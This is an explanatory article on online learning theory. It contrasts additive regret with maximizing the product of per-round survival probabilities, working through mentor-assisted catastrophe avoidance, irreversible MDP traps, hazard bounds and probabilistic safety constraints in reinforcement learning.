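# Maximizing the probability of never suffering a catastrophe: multiplicative objectives and additive regret

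## Online learning, regret and errors that cannot be undone

Online learning is the part of machine learning theory that studies programs that must act while they learn. The program, called the learner, receives data one piece at a time, makes a decision about each piece, and uses feedback to adjust before the next one. Theorists usually score a learner by adding up what it earns over the whole run. This works well for a website choosing which headline to show, but badly for a surgical robot, because later successful operations cannot undo a fatal cut. The most important measure for the robot is its chance of completing the whole run without such an error, which is the product of its chances of getting through each step. Maximizing this product can lead to quite different behaviour from maximizing the sum.

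### The protocol and additive regret

The basic protocol is a repeated game over $T$ rounds, where $T$ is the horizon. In round $t$:

1. The learner observes an input $x_t$, a description of the present situation.
2. It chooses an action $y_t$ from a finite set.
3. It receives a payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$, a number between 0 and 1.

Then round $t+1$ starts. This setup does not specify how the inputs and payoffs are generated. Classical statistics would assume independent draws from one distribution. Orabona's (2019) textbook *Online Learning* drops that assumption and lets an adversary choose the data, possibly to make the learner fail.

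Feedback varies too. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, separates full feedback, where the learner finds out after each round what every action would have earned, from bandit feedback, where it finds out only about the action it took. (The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, which is why theorists also call the actions "arms".)

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every input. To judge a learner, theorists pick a comparison policy $\pi^*$, often the best fixed policy in hindsight out of some set, and work out how much more it would have earned on the same inputs. The difference is the additive regret:

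$$R_T^{+} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^*(x_t)) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t).$$

Suppose a news site has five visitors and earns 1 from each visitor who clicks and 0 from each who doesn't. The input is the visitor's device, and the comparison policy shows sport on phones and politics on laptops.

| Round | Input | Comparison policy | Payoff | Learner | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
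| 1 | phone | sport | 1 | politics | 0 |
| 2 | laptop | politics | 1 | politics | 1 |
| 3 | phone | sport | 0 | sport | 0 |
| 4 | laptop | politics | 1 | sport | 0 |
| 5 | phone | sport | 1 | sport | 1 |
| Sum | | | 4 | | 2 |

The additive regret is 4 − 2 = 2, or 0.4 per round. Round 3 adds no regret because neither side gets a click. Regret is measured by comparison so that a visitor whom nobody could have interested doesn't count against the learner.

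### Why slow growth counts as success

Orabona motivates regret with a guessing game. In each round an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared error. If the numbers come independently from one distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, even a player who knows the distribution has an expected total loss of $\sigma^2 T$ over $T$ rounds. It therefore makes sense to measure the excess over $\sigma^2 T$, and a player has in effect learned the game if the excess per round tends to zero. Orabona then drops the assumption about the distribution and measures the excess over the loss of the best single guess in hindsight. The simple strategy of guessing the average of all the numbers so far has regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$ on any sequence, which for a million rounds is about 59, or 0.00006 per round.

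Theorists call an algorithm "no-regret" when its regret grows more slowly than $T$, or sublinearly, written $o(T)$. The name oversells it a little. Total regret may still grow without limit; only the average has to vanish. If regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the total rises from 10 at a horizon of 100 rounds to 1,000 at a horizon of a million, while the regret per round falls from 0.1 to 0.001. In the long run such a learner earns as much per round as the comparison policy, and for clicks that is all anyone could want. (The word itself had a critic early on. The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the quantity in 1951 and disliked the name, which he thought "charged with emotion".)

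A regret of 1,000 over a million rounds can come from a thousand rounds in which the learner earned 0 and the comparison policy earned 1. The regret criterion doesn't restrict what happened in those thousand rounds, beyond the payoff of 0.

### Three ways of choosing actions

Hedge keeps a weight on each of $K$ policies, often called experts, and in each round follows one chosen at random with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies every policy's weight by $e^{-\eta \cdot \text{loss}}$, where the loss is that policy's loss in the round and $\eta$ is a learning rate. With $\eta = 0.5$, a policy that suffers a loss of 1 keeps about 61% of its weight, so the weight of a bad policy shrinks quickly but never reaches zero. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced the algorithm in 1997. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) gives an upper bound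 of order $\sqrt{T \log K}$ on its worst-case regret over a horizon of $T$ rounds. The best learning rate depends on the horizon, and the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) sets it to $\sqrt{2\ln K / T}$.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule works with bandit feedback. It adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, with larger bonuses for arms that have had few tries, and picks the arm with the highest total. This is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. The learner gains if the optimistic estimate is right, and otherwise the estimate drops quickly and the rule moves on to another arm. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives the optimal regret for $A$ arms as order $\sqrt{AT}$, which UCB attains.

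Epsilon-greedy is a cruder rule that picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the arm with the best average so far. The random picks are needed because a purely greedy rule can underrate the best arm after a single unlucky pull and never return to it, so its regret grows in proportion to $T$ (*A survey on multi-player bandits*, 2022). But a constant $\varepsilon$ also gives linear regret, since the learner never stops picking at random (about 500 times in 10,000 rounds if $\varepsilon$ is 0.05). Letting $\varepsilon$ shrink at a suitable rate makes the regret sublinear.

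UCB and epsilon-greedy learn that an arm is bad by pulling it. Hedge can lower the weight of a policy it didn't follow, but it starts with equal weights, so in the first round it is as likely to follow the worst policy as the best.

This is harmless as long as a bad round can lose only a limited amount, which the protocol guarantees by keeping payoffs between 0 and 1. Liaw and Plaut (2025) single out this assumption in *Learning When Not to Learn*. When rewards are bounded, a learner can ignore risk, try everything and make up the losses later, as standard bandit algorithms do when they begin by pulling every arm at least once. Liaw and Plaut remove the bound on losses. In their model, the learner can always abstain for a reward of zero, while acting can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. They construct a case in which any algorithm that always acts in the first round, regardless of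 the input, has infinite expected regret.

### Catastrophes, hazards and mentors

The product objective comes from *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), which uses "catastrophe" for any kind of irreparable harm. This includes large disasters, such as bioterrorism or losing control of an AI system, but also a serious medical error, a crashed robotic vehicle or a discriminatory prison sentence. In the basic model, later rounds no longer matter once a catastrophe occurs.

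In the surgical robot example, the input is what the robot's cameras and sensors register, and the actions include cutting in different places and stopping. If a cut in a given situation has a 0.999 chance of doing no irreparable harm, the round's survival probability is 0.999 and its hazard is 0.001.

A human surgeon stands by as the robot's mentor, a supervisor who has their own policy and is not necessarily the best surgeon. The robot can query the mentor in any round. The mentor then shows the action they would take in that situation, and the robot takes it, so the round has the survival probability of the mentor's action. The robot can also use that action as an example for similar inputs later.

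Queries matter even more because the robot can't observe its own payoffs. After a cut, it may observe that the patient is fine, but it can't tell whether the hazard was one in ten or one in ten thousand. In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner never observes a payoff and gets all its information about which actions are safe from the mentor. In this respect it is worse off than an ordinary bandit algorithm, which observes the payoff of each action it takes.

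### States with no way out

Irreversibility also appears in a second framework, the Markov decision process (MDP), and researchers switch between the two. An MDP models an environment whose state changes in response to what the learner does. At each step the learner picks an action and collects a reward, and the environment moves to a new state at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The transition function gives these probabilities. For the robot, the states might be "patient stable", "patient bleeding" and "patient dead".

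The last of these is an absorbing state, because once the process enters it, every action leads back to it. Liaw and Plaut call an inescapable state with poor reward a "trap". Much of the standard theory of learning in MDPs avoids traps by assumption. Some of it assumes that the environment resets at the start of each episode, as in a video game, and some assumes that the learner can reach any state from any other, but neither assumption holds when a patient can die.

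*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces the difficulty to a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The learner has two actions. One leads to a state with high reward forever, the other to a state with low reward forever, and the learner has no way to know which is which. Trial and error doesn't help because the learner can't undo its first choice. No algorithm can guarantee a good result without another source of information, such as a mentor.

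The same example shows a problem with applying the additive regret formula to an MDP. The formula evaluates the comparison policy on the inputs that the learner actually met, so a learner that has landed in Hell has no regret from then on, because all actions there are equally bad. Plaut and colleagues avoid this in their MDP work by running the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state. A learner in Hell then trails a mentor in Heaven by $T - 1$, close to the largest regret possible.

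### The proposal to maximize a product

Plaut, Zhu and Russell first posted their paper in February 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. They keep the simple protocol, in which the comparison policy faces the learner's own inputs, and put the trap into the payoff. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ becomes the probability of no catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened before. The learner's aim is to maximize

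$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t),$$

which, by the chain rule of probability, is the chance of reaching the end of the run without a catastrophe. The product runs over the payoffs the learner gets while it is learning. A policy that is perfectly safe once training ends doesn't help if the training itself killed someone.

An earlier Alignment Forum post, *Online learning 3: adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes*, considers a learner that must decide when exploring is worth the risk. It assumes that the learner's beliefs about the risks contain some grain of truth, but it still aims for sublinear regret. Plaut and colleagues cite earlier work on maximizing a product of payoffs. The regret bounds in that work are also sublinear, and its learners observe their payoffs in every round.

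Plaut and colleagues want the total regret, measured against the mentor's policy, to tend to zero as the horizon $T$ grows, whereas the standard theory requires this only of the average regret per round. They call the stricter property subconstant regret. The two requirements differ by a factor of $T$. At a horizon of 10,000, a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ is 100 in total, or 0.01 per round, while a regret of $1/\sqrt{T}$ is only 0.01 in total. If the payoffs are survival probabilities, the stricter requirement is the natural one, since a hazard that averages 0.01 per round over 10,000 rounds makes a catastrophe almost certain. They also want the learner to become self-sufficient, so the number of queries to the mentor has to grow more slowly than $T$.

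Subconstant regret means that the total regret over a run tends to zero as the length of the run grows. Within a single run, the total can't fall if the mentor always picks the best action, because each round either adds to it or leaves it unchanged. The learner knows the horizon at the start and sets its parameters accordingly, much as Hedge sets its learning rate. For a longer run, it uses a stricter threshold for when a situation counts as unfamiliar enough to ask the mentor. A run of a million rounds can therefore end with less total regret than a run of ten thousand.

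None of this changes the first two steps of the protocol, and every payoff stays between 0 and 1. A single round with payoff 0 lowers the sum of payoffs, which may be in the millions, by at most 1, but it makes their product 0.

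## How the risks of single rounds combine into one survival probability

The survival product comes from the chain rule, which holds for any sequence of events. Let $A_t$ be the event that round $t$ passes without a catastrophe. Then

$$P(A_1, \dots, A_T) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\,P(A_3 \mid A_1, A_2) \cdots P(A_T \mid A_1, \dots, A_{T-1}).$$

Each factor on the right is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in one round, given that none occurred in earlier rounds. This probability is the payoff that Plaut and colleagues multiply.

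The chain rule expresses the probability of surviving every round as a product. It doesn't require the rounds to be independent, because each factor is the probability of surviving one round given survival of the earlier ones. *Bi-objective trail-planning for a robot team orienteering in a hazardous environment* (2024), which plans routes for robots that may not survive every stretch of trail, gets the same kind of product by assuming that the stretches are independent.

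Suppose one surgical robot in ten has a hidden fault that makes every cut fatal with probability 0.5, and the other nine never harm anyone. For a robot picked at random, the hazard of the first cut is 0.05. If the patient survives, the probability of a fault falls from 0.1 to about 0.053, so the hazard of the second cut is only about 0.026. The probability of surviving both cuts is the product 0.95 × 0.974, or 0.925. Adding 0.9 for the sound robots and 0.1 × 0.25 for the faulty ones gives the same answer. Treating the cuts as independent, with a hazard of 0.05 each, gives 0.9025. The error is small for two cuts, but over 100 cuts the same method gives 0.006 when the true figure is 0.9.

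### Learners that choose at random

Hedge and epsilon-greedy pick some actions at random, so two runs of the same algorithm can have different products. The overall chance of survival is then the expected value of the product:

$$P(\text{no catastrophe}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)\right].$$

Del Moral, Hu and Wu (2011) give a general version in *On the concentration properties of Interacting particle processes*. A particle moves at random, and at each step it either survives, with a probability that depends on where it is, or moves permanently to a "cemetery" state. Its chance of still being alive after $n$ steps is the expected product of the survival probabilities along the path of a particle that moves the same way but never dies. This chance also equals the product, over the $n$ steps, of the average survival probability among the particles still alive at each step.

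Multiplying each round's survival probability, averaged over all runs, can give the wrong overall survival probability. For example, suppose a learner chooses for 50 rounds between two actions with survival probabilities 1 and 0.9 per round. If it tosses a fair coin in every round, it survives with probability $0.95^{50}$, about 0.077. If it tosses the coin once and sticks with the result, it survives with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.9^{50}$, about 0.503. The expected payoff is 0.95 per round either way, and the expected sum is 47.5. The single toss gives a higher survival probability because it confines the risk to half of the runs.

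### Bounds from the total hazard

Let $h_t$ be the hazard of round $t$, $H$ the total hazard and $S$ the survival product, so that $S = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_T)$. Knowing $H$ alone is enough to put limits on $S$ from both sides:

$$1 - H \;\le\; S \;\le\; e^{-H}.$$

For the lower bound, consider the round in which the catastrophe happens. To have it in round $t$, the learner must first survive rounds 1 to $t-1$, with probability $S_{t-1}$ (where $S_0 = 1$), and then fail. The run can end in only one round, so these probabilities add up to the total chance of a catastrophe:

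$$1 - S = \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_{t-1}\,h_t \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t = H.$$

The upper bound uses the inequality $1 + x \le e^x$. Doerr (2018), in *Probabilistic Tools for the Analysis of Randomized Optimization Heuristics*, proves it by noting that $e^x - 1 - x$ has its only minimum at $x = 0$, where it equals 0. Setting $x = -h_t$ gives $1 - h_t \le e^{-h_t}$, and multiplying over all rounds gives $S \le e^{-H}$.

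When the total hazard $H$ is small, the bounds are nearly equal. Doerr also gives the upper bound $1 - H + H^2/2$ on the survival probability, so with a total hazard of 0.01 the chance of a catastrophe lies between 0.00995 and 0.01. Adding the hazards therefore gives almost the same result as multiplying the survival probabilities. The product objective is strict, since a learner needs an average hazard of about one in a million per round to survive 10,000 rounds with probability 0.99.

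The lower bound is useless once $H$ reaches 1. No lower bound based on $H$ alone can avoid this, since a single round with hazard 1 has $H = 1$ and $S = 0$, while a thousand rounds with hazard 0.001 each also have $H = 1$ but $S \approx 0.368$. If every hazard is small, though, $S$ stays close to $e^{-H}$. Doerr lists the inequality $1 - h \ge e^{-h-h^2}$ for $h$ up to 2/3, which implies that $S \ge e^{-(1+\varepsilon)H}$ whenever no hazard exceeds some $\varepsilon \le 2/3$. Together with the upper bound $e^{-H}$, this puts $S$ between 0.3675 and 0.3679 for the thousand rounds.

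A learner can therefore err in every round without its survival probability tending to 0, provided the hazard of each error is small enough relative to the number of rounds, $T$. Plaut and colleagues consider a case in which a learner picks the wrong action every time, at a hazard of at most $L/(2T)$ per round, where $L$ is a constant of the problem. The total hazard is then at most $L/2$ for any $T$, and the guaranteed survival probability, $(1 - L/(2T))^T$, tends to $e^{-L/2}$ as $T$ grows.

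### Surviving forever

If the run never ends, the survival probability is an infinite product, which is positive exactly when the hazards have a finite sum and none of them equals 1.

Both directions follow from the bounds. If the sum is infinite, $e^{-H}$ goes to 0 as the rounds accumulate, and so does the product, which is at most $e^{-H}$. If the sum is finite, then after some round the remaining hazards add up to less than 1/2, so the chance of surviving all the remaining rounds is at least 1/2. There are only finitely many earlier rounds, so if none has hazard 1, the chance of surviving them is also positive, and so is the full product.

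In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) applies this to anything that might last indefinitely, from a civilization to the data on a hard drive, and calls a sequence of survival probabilities "survivable" if its infinite product is above zero. No sequence with a constant hazard is survivable, however small the hazard. One of Eubanks's survivable plans is to store data on one drive in the first year, add another drive each year, and rebuild any drive that fails. If each drive has an even chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They sum to 1, and the data survive forever with probability 0.289.

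The plan's yearly hazard of $1/2^n$ is correct only if the $n$ drives fail independently within each year. Independence between years isn't needed, because the chain rule accounts for that dependence. Eubanks points out that any constant yearly chance of losing all the copies at once, say to a comet, brings the infinite product back to zero.

It isn't enough for the hazards to shrink towards zero; they have to shrink fast enough. Suppose first that the hazard in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. The survival probability of the round is $t/(t+1)$, and in the product each numerator cancels the denominator before it:

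$$S_T = \frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac34 \cdots \frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

This tends to zero. The total hazard, $\frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{T+1}$, grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of $T$, so the average hazard per round tends to zero as well.

Now suppose the hazard is $1/(t+1)^2$. The survival probability of round $t$ factors as

$$1 - \frac{1}{(t+1)^2} = \frac{t}{t+1} \cdot \frac{t+2}{t+1}.$$

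The first fractions multiply to $1/(T+1)$, as before. The second ones, $\frac32 \cdot \frac43 \cdots \frac{T+2}{T+1}$, multiply to $(T+2)/2$. Therefore

$$S_T = \frac{T+2}{2(T+1)} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac12.$$

The total hazard tends to $\pi^2/6 - 1$, about 0.645, for which the two bounds are 0.355 and 0.525.

| Rounds | Average hazard, $1/(t+1)$ | Survival, $1/(t+1)$ | Average hazard, $1/(t+1)^2$ | Survival, $1/(t+1)^2$ |
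|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.202 | 0.091 | 0.056 | 0.545 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.0099 | 0.0064 | 0.505 |
| 1,000 | 0.0065 | 0.0010 | 0.00064 | 0.5005 |

In one case, an average hazard of 0.0064 over 100 rounds gives a survival probability of about one half, while in the other, an almost identical average over 1,000 rounds gives one in a thousand. Survival depends on the average hazard multiplied by the number of rounds.

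### The product as an ordinary expected reward

The survival product $S$ can also be written as an expected sum of rewards in an MDP. The MDP has an absorbing dead state, which the process enters in round $t$ with probability $h_t$ if it is still alive. The only reward is 1 for being alive after round $T$, so the expected total reward is $1 \cdot S + 0 \cdot (1 - S) = S$.

Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, reach this form from a product of indicators, each equal to 1 if the state at that step is safe and 0 if not. The expected value of the product is the probability of staying safe throughout. When the unsafe state is absorbing, the product equals its last indicator, because a process that is safe at the end can never have been unsafe. If the process can leave the unsafe region, they add a binary variable to the state to record whether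 it has ever been there.

Without a dead state or a variable of this kind, no reward based on the present state alone can represent the safety probability, because each factor of that probability depends on the earlier steps, as *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation* (2024) explains. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) instead assigns a single cost of 1 when the process passes from an error state into the absorbing state, which makes the expected total cost equal to the probability of failure. Standard methods such as dynamic programming apply to either form.

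Sums and products differ partly because they reflect two different reward schemes. The usual sum, $\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_T$, continues to count rewards after a catastrophe. It adds each round's survival probability given no earlier catastrophe, even if the learner had almost no chance of reaching that round. If the hazard in round $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, the sum over 1,000 rounds is about 993.5 out of a possible 1,000, but the probability of surviving every round is about 0.001.

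### Expected lifetime

A third scheme pays 1 for every round that the learner completes alive and nothing after death. The expected total is then the expected lifetime, the average number of rounds completed before a catastrophe or the end of the run:

$$\text{expected lifetime} = S_1 + S_2 + \dots + S_T.$$

With hazards of $1/(t+1)$ and a horizon of 1,000, this comes to about 6.5 rounds. With hazards of $1/(t+1)^2$ it is about 503.

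As the number of rounds goes to infinity, the expected fraction of rounds survived approaches the product of the per-round survival probabilities. Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, assign a reward of 1 to each step in the permitted states and 0 to every step after the process has left them. They show that the best achievable long-run average of this reward equals the best achievable probability of staying safe forever. This is because a run that leaves the permitted states has a finite total reward and so a long-run average of 0, while a run that never leaves averages 1.

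Over a finite horizon the two can differ a lot. For example, in a run of 100 rounds, one policy might take a risk of 0.5 in the first round and none afterwards, while another takes the same risk only in the last round.

| Policy | Usual sum | Survival product | Expected lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in round 1 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Risk in round 100 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 99.5 |

The order of the hazards affects the lifetime but not the sum or the product. If the 100 rounds are the steps of one operation, which is worth nothing unless the patient is alive at the end, the two policies are equally good. For a delivery robot that does something useful every day until it crashes, taking the risk late is clearly better.

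### Hazards that the learner never sees

All of these calculations take the hazards as known, but the learner never observes them. Plaut and colleagues allow that, at best, it may sometimes notice a "close call".

The learner also cannot estimate a hazard the way a news site estimates a click rate, by trying a headline a thousand times and counting the clicks. The first catastrophe ends the run, so until then the learner's record consists entirely of safe rounds. If the hazard is constant at 0.003, the probability of 1,000 safe rounds is still about 0.05. Such a record is therefore weak evidence against a hazard of 0.003, which would make a catastrophe in the next 1,000 rounds about 95% likely. Estimation is even harder when the risk changes between rounds, as it does for a surgical robot that operates on a slightly different patient each time.

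### Harms that don't end the run

The product also assumes that one failure is final. Schmid and colleagues contrast a crashed aircraft with an office that reaches 26 °C on a summer day when the target is 23 °C. The office can cool down again, so the chance that it never exceeds the target matters little.

Some harms are permanent but don't end the run. A court can't give back the years someone served under a discriminatory prison sentence, but the next defendant's case matters just as much. In their later work on MDPs, Plaut and colleagues suggest reading the additive objective in such cases as the "total amount of irreversible damage". If $h_t$ is the chance of a discriminatory sentence in case $t$, whatever happened in earlier cases, then the total hazard $H$ is the expected number of discriminatory sentences. A court with $H = 5$ should want to reduce it to 2, even though the chance of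 avoiding discriminatory sentences entirely is low either way.

Other losses don't happen in any particular round. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses the multiplication rule, again without assuming independence, to calculate the chance that a catastrophe involving AI leads to a permanent loss of humanity's future potential. But it adds that people could also permanently lose meaningful agency through gradual institutional change, without any such catastrophe. If "catastrophe" means only a sudden disaster, the survival product could stay at 1 throughout that decline.

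## When the sum and the product prefer different policies

Over $T$ rounds, the sum of payoffs equals $T - H$, where $H$ is the total hazard, so ranking policies by the sum ranks them only by total hazard. The survival product also depends on how the hazard is distributed across the rounds of a run and across different runs, and it barely changes once it is close to zero. A policy can therefore have a higher sum than another but a lower chance of survival.

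### Concentrated and spread-out risk

Two surgical robots each make 100 cuts in an operation. One works flawlessly except at cut 40, where it always severs an artery and kills the patient. The other has a slight tremor, which gives every cut a 2% chance of being fatal.

| Robot | Sum of payoffs | Total hazard | Survival product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severs an artery at cut 40 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Tremor | 98 | 2 | 0.133 |

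The robot that kills every patient has the higher sum because the sum includes a payoff of 1 for each of the 60 cuts after the severed artery, when the patient is already dead. The robot with the tremor has twice the total hazard, but about 13 in 100 of its patients survive.

For a fixed total hazard, survival is highest when every round has the same hazard. This follows from the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which the $T$-th root of the product of $T$ nonnegative numbers is at most their ordinary average. The average payoff is $1 - H/T$, so

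$$S \le \left(1 - \frac{H}{T}\right)^T,$$

with equality only if all the payoffs are the same. To see why, take two rounds with payoffs $a$ and $b$ and give both of them the average, $(a+b)/2$. The sum doesn't change, but the product of the two payoffs becomes

$$\left(\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2 = ab + \left(\frac{a-b}{2}\right)^2,$$

which is larger than $ab$ unless $a = b$. Evening out two unequal rounds therefore always raises the survival product, provided no other round is certain to be fatal.

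With a total hazard of 1, the probability of survival is 0 if all the hazard falls in one round and 0.25 if two rounds share it equally. Ten rounds at 10% give 0.349, and a hundred rounds at 1% give 0.366. Most of the gain comes from avoiding any round that is very likely to be fatal, and spreading the hazard more thinly after that adds little.

A total hazard of $H$ spread very thinly over many rounds gives a survival probability of about $e^{-H}$. One round with a hazard of 0.5 is therefore as bad as a thinly spread total of about 0.69, and one round with a hazard of 0.9 is as bad as a total of about 2.3. No finite total spread this way is as bad as one round with a hazard of 1. For one round with a hazard of 0.01, the equivalent total is about 0.01005, so concentrating that little risk in one round hardly matters.

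### Committing to a choice or choosing afresh

The advantage of tossing a coin once rather than in every round is clearest when one action is perfectly safe and the other is certainly fatal. The expected sum over $T$ rounds is $T/2$ either way. A learner that commits to the first toss survives with probability 1/2, but one that tosses every round must draw the safe action every time, which has probability $2^{-T}$, or about one in a million over 20 rounds.

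The expected sum depends only on how likely each action is in each round. For survival it also matters which actions occur together in the same run. If each action has the same payoff in every round, committing is never worse. Let $\mu$ be the payoff of an action drawn at random. A learner that commits survives with probability $\mathbb{E}[\mu^T]$, and one that draws again every round survives with probability $(\mathbb{E}[\mu])^T$. The function $x^T$ is convex on $[0,1]$, meaning that it curves upwards, and the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average (Jensen's inequality). Hence

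$$\mathbb{E}[\mu^T] \ge (\mathbb{E}[\mu])^T.$$

This is consistent with the earlier result that even hazards are best, because that result concerned the rounds within one run, while committing makes the hazard uneven between runs. If every run has a total hazard of 1, spread thinly over many rounds, about 37% of runs survive. If half of the runs have a total hazard of 0 and the other half have 2, the average is still 1, but about 57% survive. The second unit of hazard ends fewer runs than the first because many of those runs would have ended anyway.

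Committing can also be worse when the safe action changes. Suppose action A is fatal in round 1 and safe in round 2, and action B is the reverse. A learner that commits to either action dies within two rounds, while one that tosses a fair coin each round survives with probability 1/4, by picking B and then A. The expected sum is 1 in both cases.

The same difference matters in reinforcement learning, where designers often limit the expected total of some measure of unsafe behavior. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can satisfy such a limit while violating safety in every run, as long as the violations are few enough. If the limit is one expected unsafe step per 100-step run, a car that makes exactly one unsafe move on every trip meets it, and so does a car that is unsafe throughout one trip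 in a hundred and safe on the rest. The chance of a completely safe trip is 0 for the first car and 0.99 for the second. Chen and colleagues consider the limit unsuitable for driving, where even one collision is unacceptable, and instead constrain the probability of staying safe for the whole run.

### When survival is already close to zero

Over 100 rounds, a hazard of 10% per round gives a sum of 90 and a survival product of about 0.00003. A hazard of 20% gives a sum of 80 and a product of about 0.0000000002. The lower hazard is better on both measures, but the products differ by so little that almost any other consideration outweighs the difference.

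The sum and the product can rank policies differently when a policy has to handle both easy and hard cases. Suppose half of a robot's patients are frail, with a 20% hazard at each of 100 cuts, and half are robust, with a 0.1% hazard at each cut. The hospital can pay to halve the hazard for frail patients or to remove it for robust ones, but not both.

| Upgrade | Average sum | Survival, frail | Survival, robust | Survival overall |
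|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.95 | below 0.000001 | 0.905 | 0.452 |
| For frail patients | 94.95 | 0.00003 | 0.905 | 0.452 |
| For robust patients | 90.00 | below 0.000001 | 1 | 0.500 |

The upgrade for frail patients raises the average sum by 5 and saves about one patient in 75,000. The other upgrade raises the sum by 0.05 and saves about one in 21. If the aim is for patients to survive the operation, the product correctly favours the second upgrade. The first upgrade's large gain in the sum comes almost entirely from cuts on patients who die anyway.

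The product is a poor measure of progress, though. Reducing the hazard from 20% to 10% is useful, perhaps as a step toward 0.01%, but it barely changes the survival product. The improvement shows much more clearly in the expected lifetime, which rises from 4 cuts to 9, and in the logarithm of the product, which rises from −22.3 to −10.5.

For the same reason, it means little for a learner to match a mentor whose own chance of survival is close to zero. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this, and think a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they think it may be better not to build the application.

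### When the rankings agree

The discrepancies shrink quickly as the total hazard $H$ falls. By the bounds given earlier, replacing the product with $1 - H$ causes an error of at most $H^2/2$, which is 0.005 when $H = 0.1$.

A designer who picks the policy with the smallest total hazard, $H$, gets a survival probability within $H^2/2$ of the best available policy's. The chosen policy survives with probability at least $1 - H$. Every other policy has a total hazard of at least $H$, so it survives with probability at most $e^{-H}$, which is no more than $1 - H + H^2/2$.

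Reversals can still happen at this level, but they matter little. A policy with a hazard of 0.1 in one round and none in the others has a total hazard of 0.1 and survives with probability 0.9. A policy with a hazard of 0.00102 in each of 100 rounds has a slightly larger total hazard, 0.102, but a slightly higher survival probability, 0.903.

Designers can use this closeness to guarantee safety over whole runs by limiting a sum. The probability of at least one unsafe step is never more than the expected number of unsafe steps, so holding the expected number to 0.05 is enough to keep a robot safe throughout a run with probability at least 0.95. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) use a limit of this kind in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on training humanoid robots and drones, but they stress that it isn't equivalent to the requirement on the whole run.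 For example, a robot that spends all 100 steps in an unsafe area in 5% of its runs, and is safe in the rest, meets the whole-run requirement, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 5, a hundred times the limit.

Mestres and colleagues also found that training worked better with a discounted sum, in which later violations count for less. Discounting weakens the guarantee slightly. Over 100 steps, with each step counting 0.1% less than the one before, their bound on the permitted risk rises from 5% to about 5.3%.

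The limit on the sum is stricter than necessary, so it can rule out policies that are safe enough and earn more reward. Chen and colleagues show that, for long runs and a learner that can represent any policy, the lost reward is at most about $\lambda\delta$. Here $\delta$ is the permitted probability of leaving the safe region, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the best attainable reward rises as the limit on the average fraction of unsafe steps loosens. If $\delta$ is 0, the two requirements are the same, since each rules out all unsafe steps. For small positive $\delta$ the loss is usually small, but $\lambda$ depends on $\delta$ and is large in problems where safety is hard to achieve.

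### Policies that are safer in every round

Sums and products are also related when the hazards are large, provided that one policy is at least as safe as the other in every round. Plaut and colleagues prove this as a lemma. If $a_1, \dots, a_T$ and $b_1, \dots, b_T$ are payoffs between 0 and 1, and $a_t \ge b_t$ in every round, then

$$a_1 a_2 \cdots a_T - b_1 b_2 \cdots b_T \;\le\; (a_1 - b_1) + (a_2 - b_2) + \dots + (a_T - b_T).$$

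The proof is by induction on the number of rounds. For a single round, the two sides are equal. Now assume that the inequality holds for $T-1$ rounds, and write $A$ and $B$ for the products of the first $T-1$ payoffs of each policy. Then

$$a_T A - b_T B = a_T(A - B) + B(a_T - b_T) \le (A - B) + (a_T - b_T).$$

The last step works because $a_T$ and $B$ are at most 1 and neither bracket is negative. By assumption, $A - B$ is at most the gap between the sums over the first $T-1$ rounds. Adding the gap in the last round gives the result. (The induction step printed in the paper wrongly takes the last payoff out of the sum as if it were a common factor, but the lemma is correct.)

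A more intuitive argument uses a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 in each round. A policy survives the round if the number is no larger than its payoff. Both policies use the same number, so the safer one survives whenever the other does. Their outcomes can differ only if the number falls between $b_t$ and $a_t$ in some round, which happens with probability $a_t - b_t$ in round $t$. The probability that this happens in at least one round is at most the sum of these differences.

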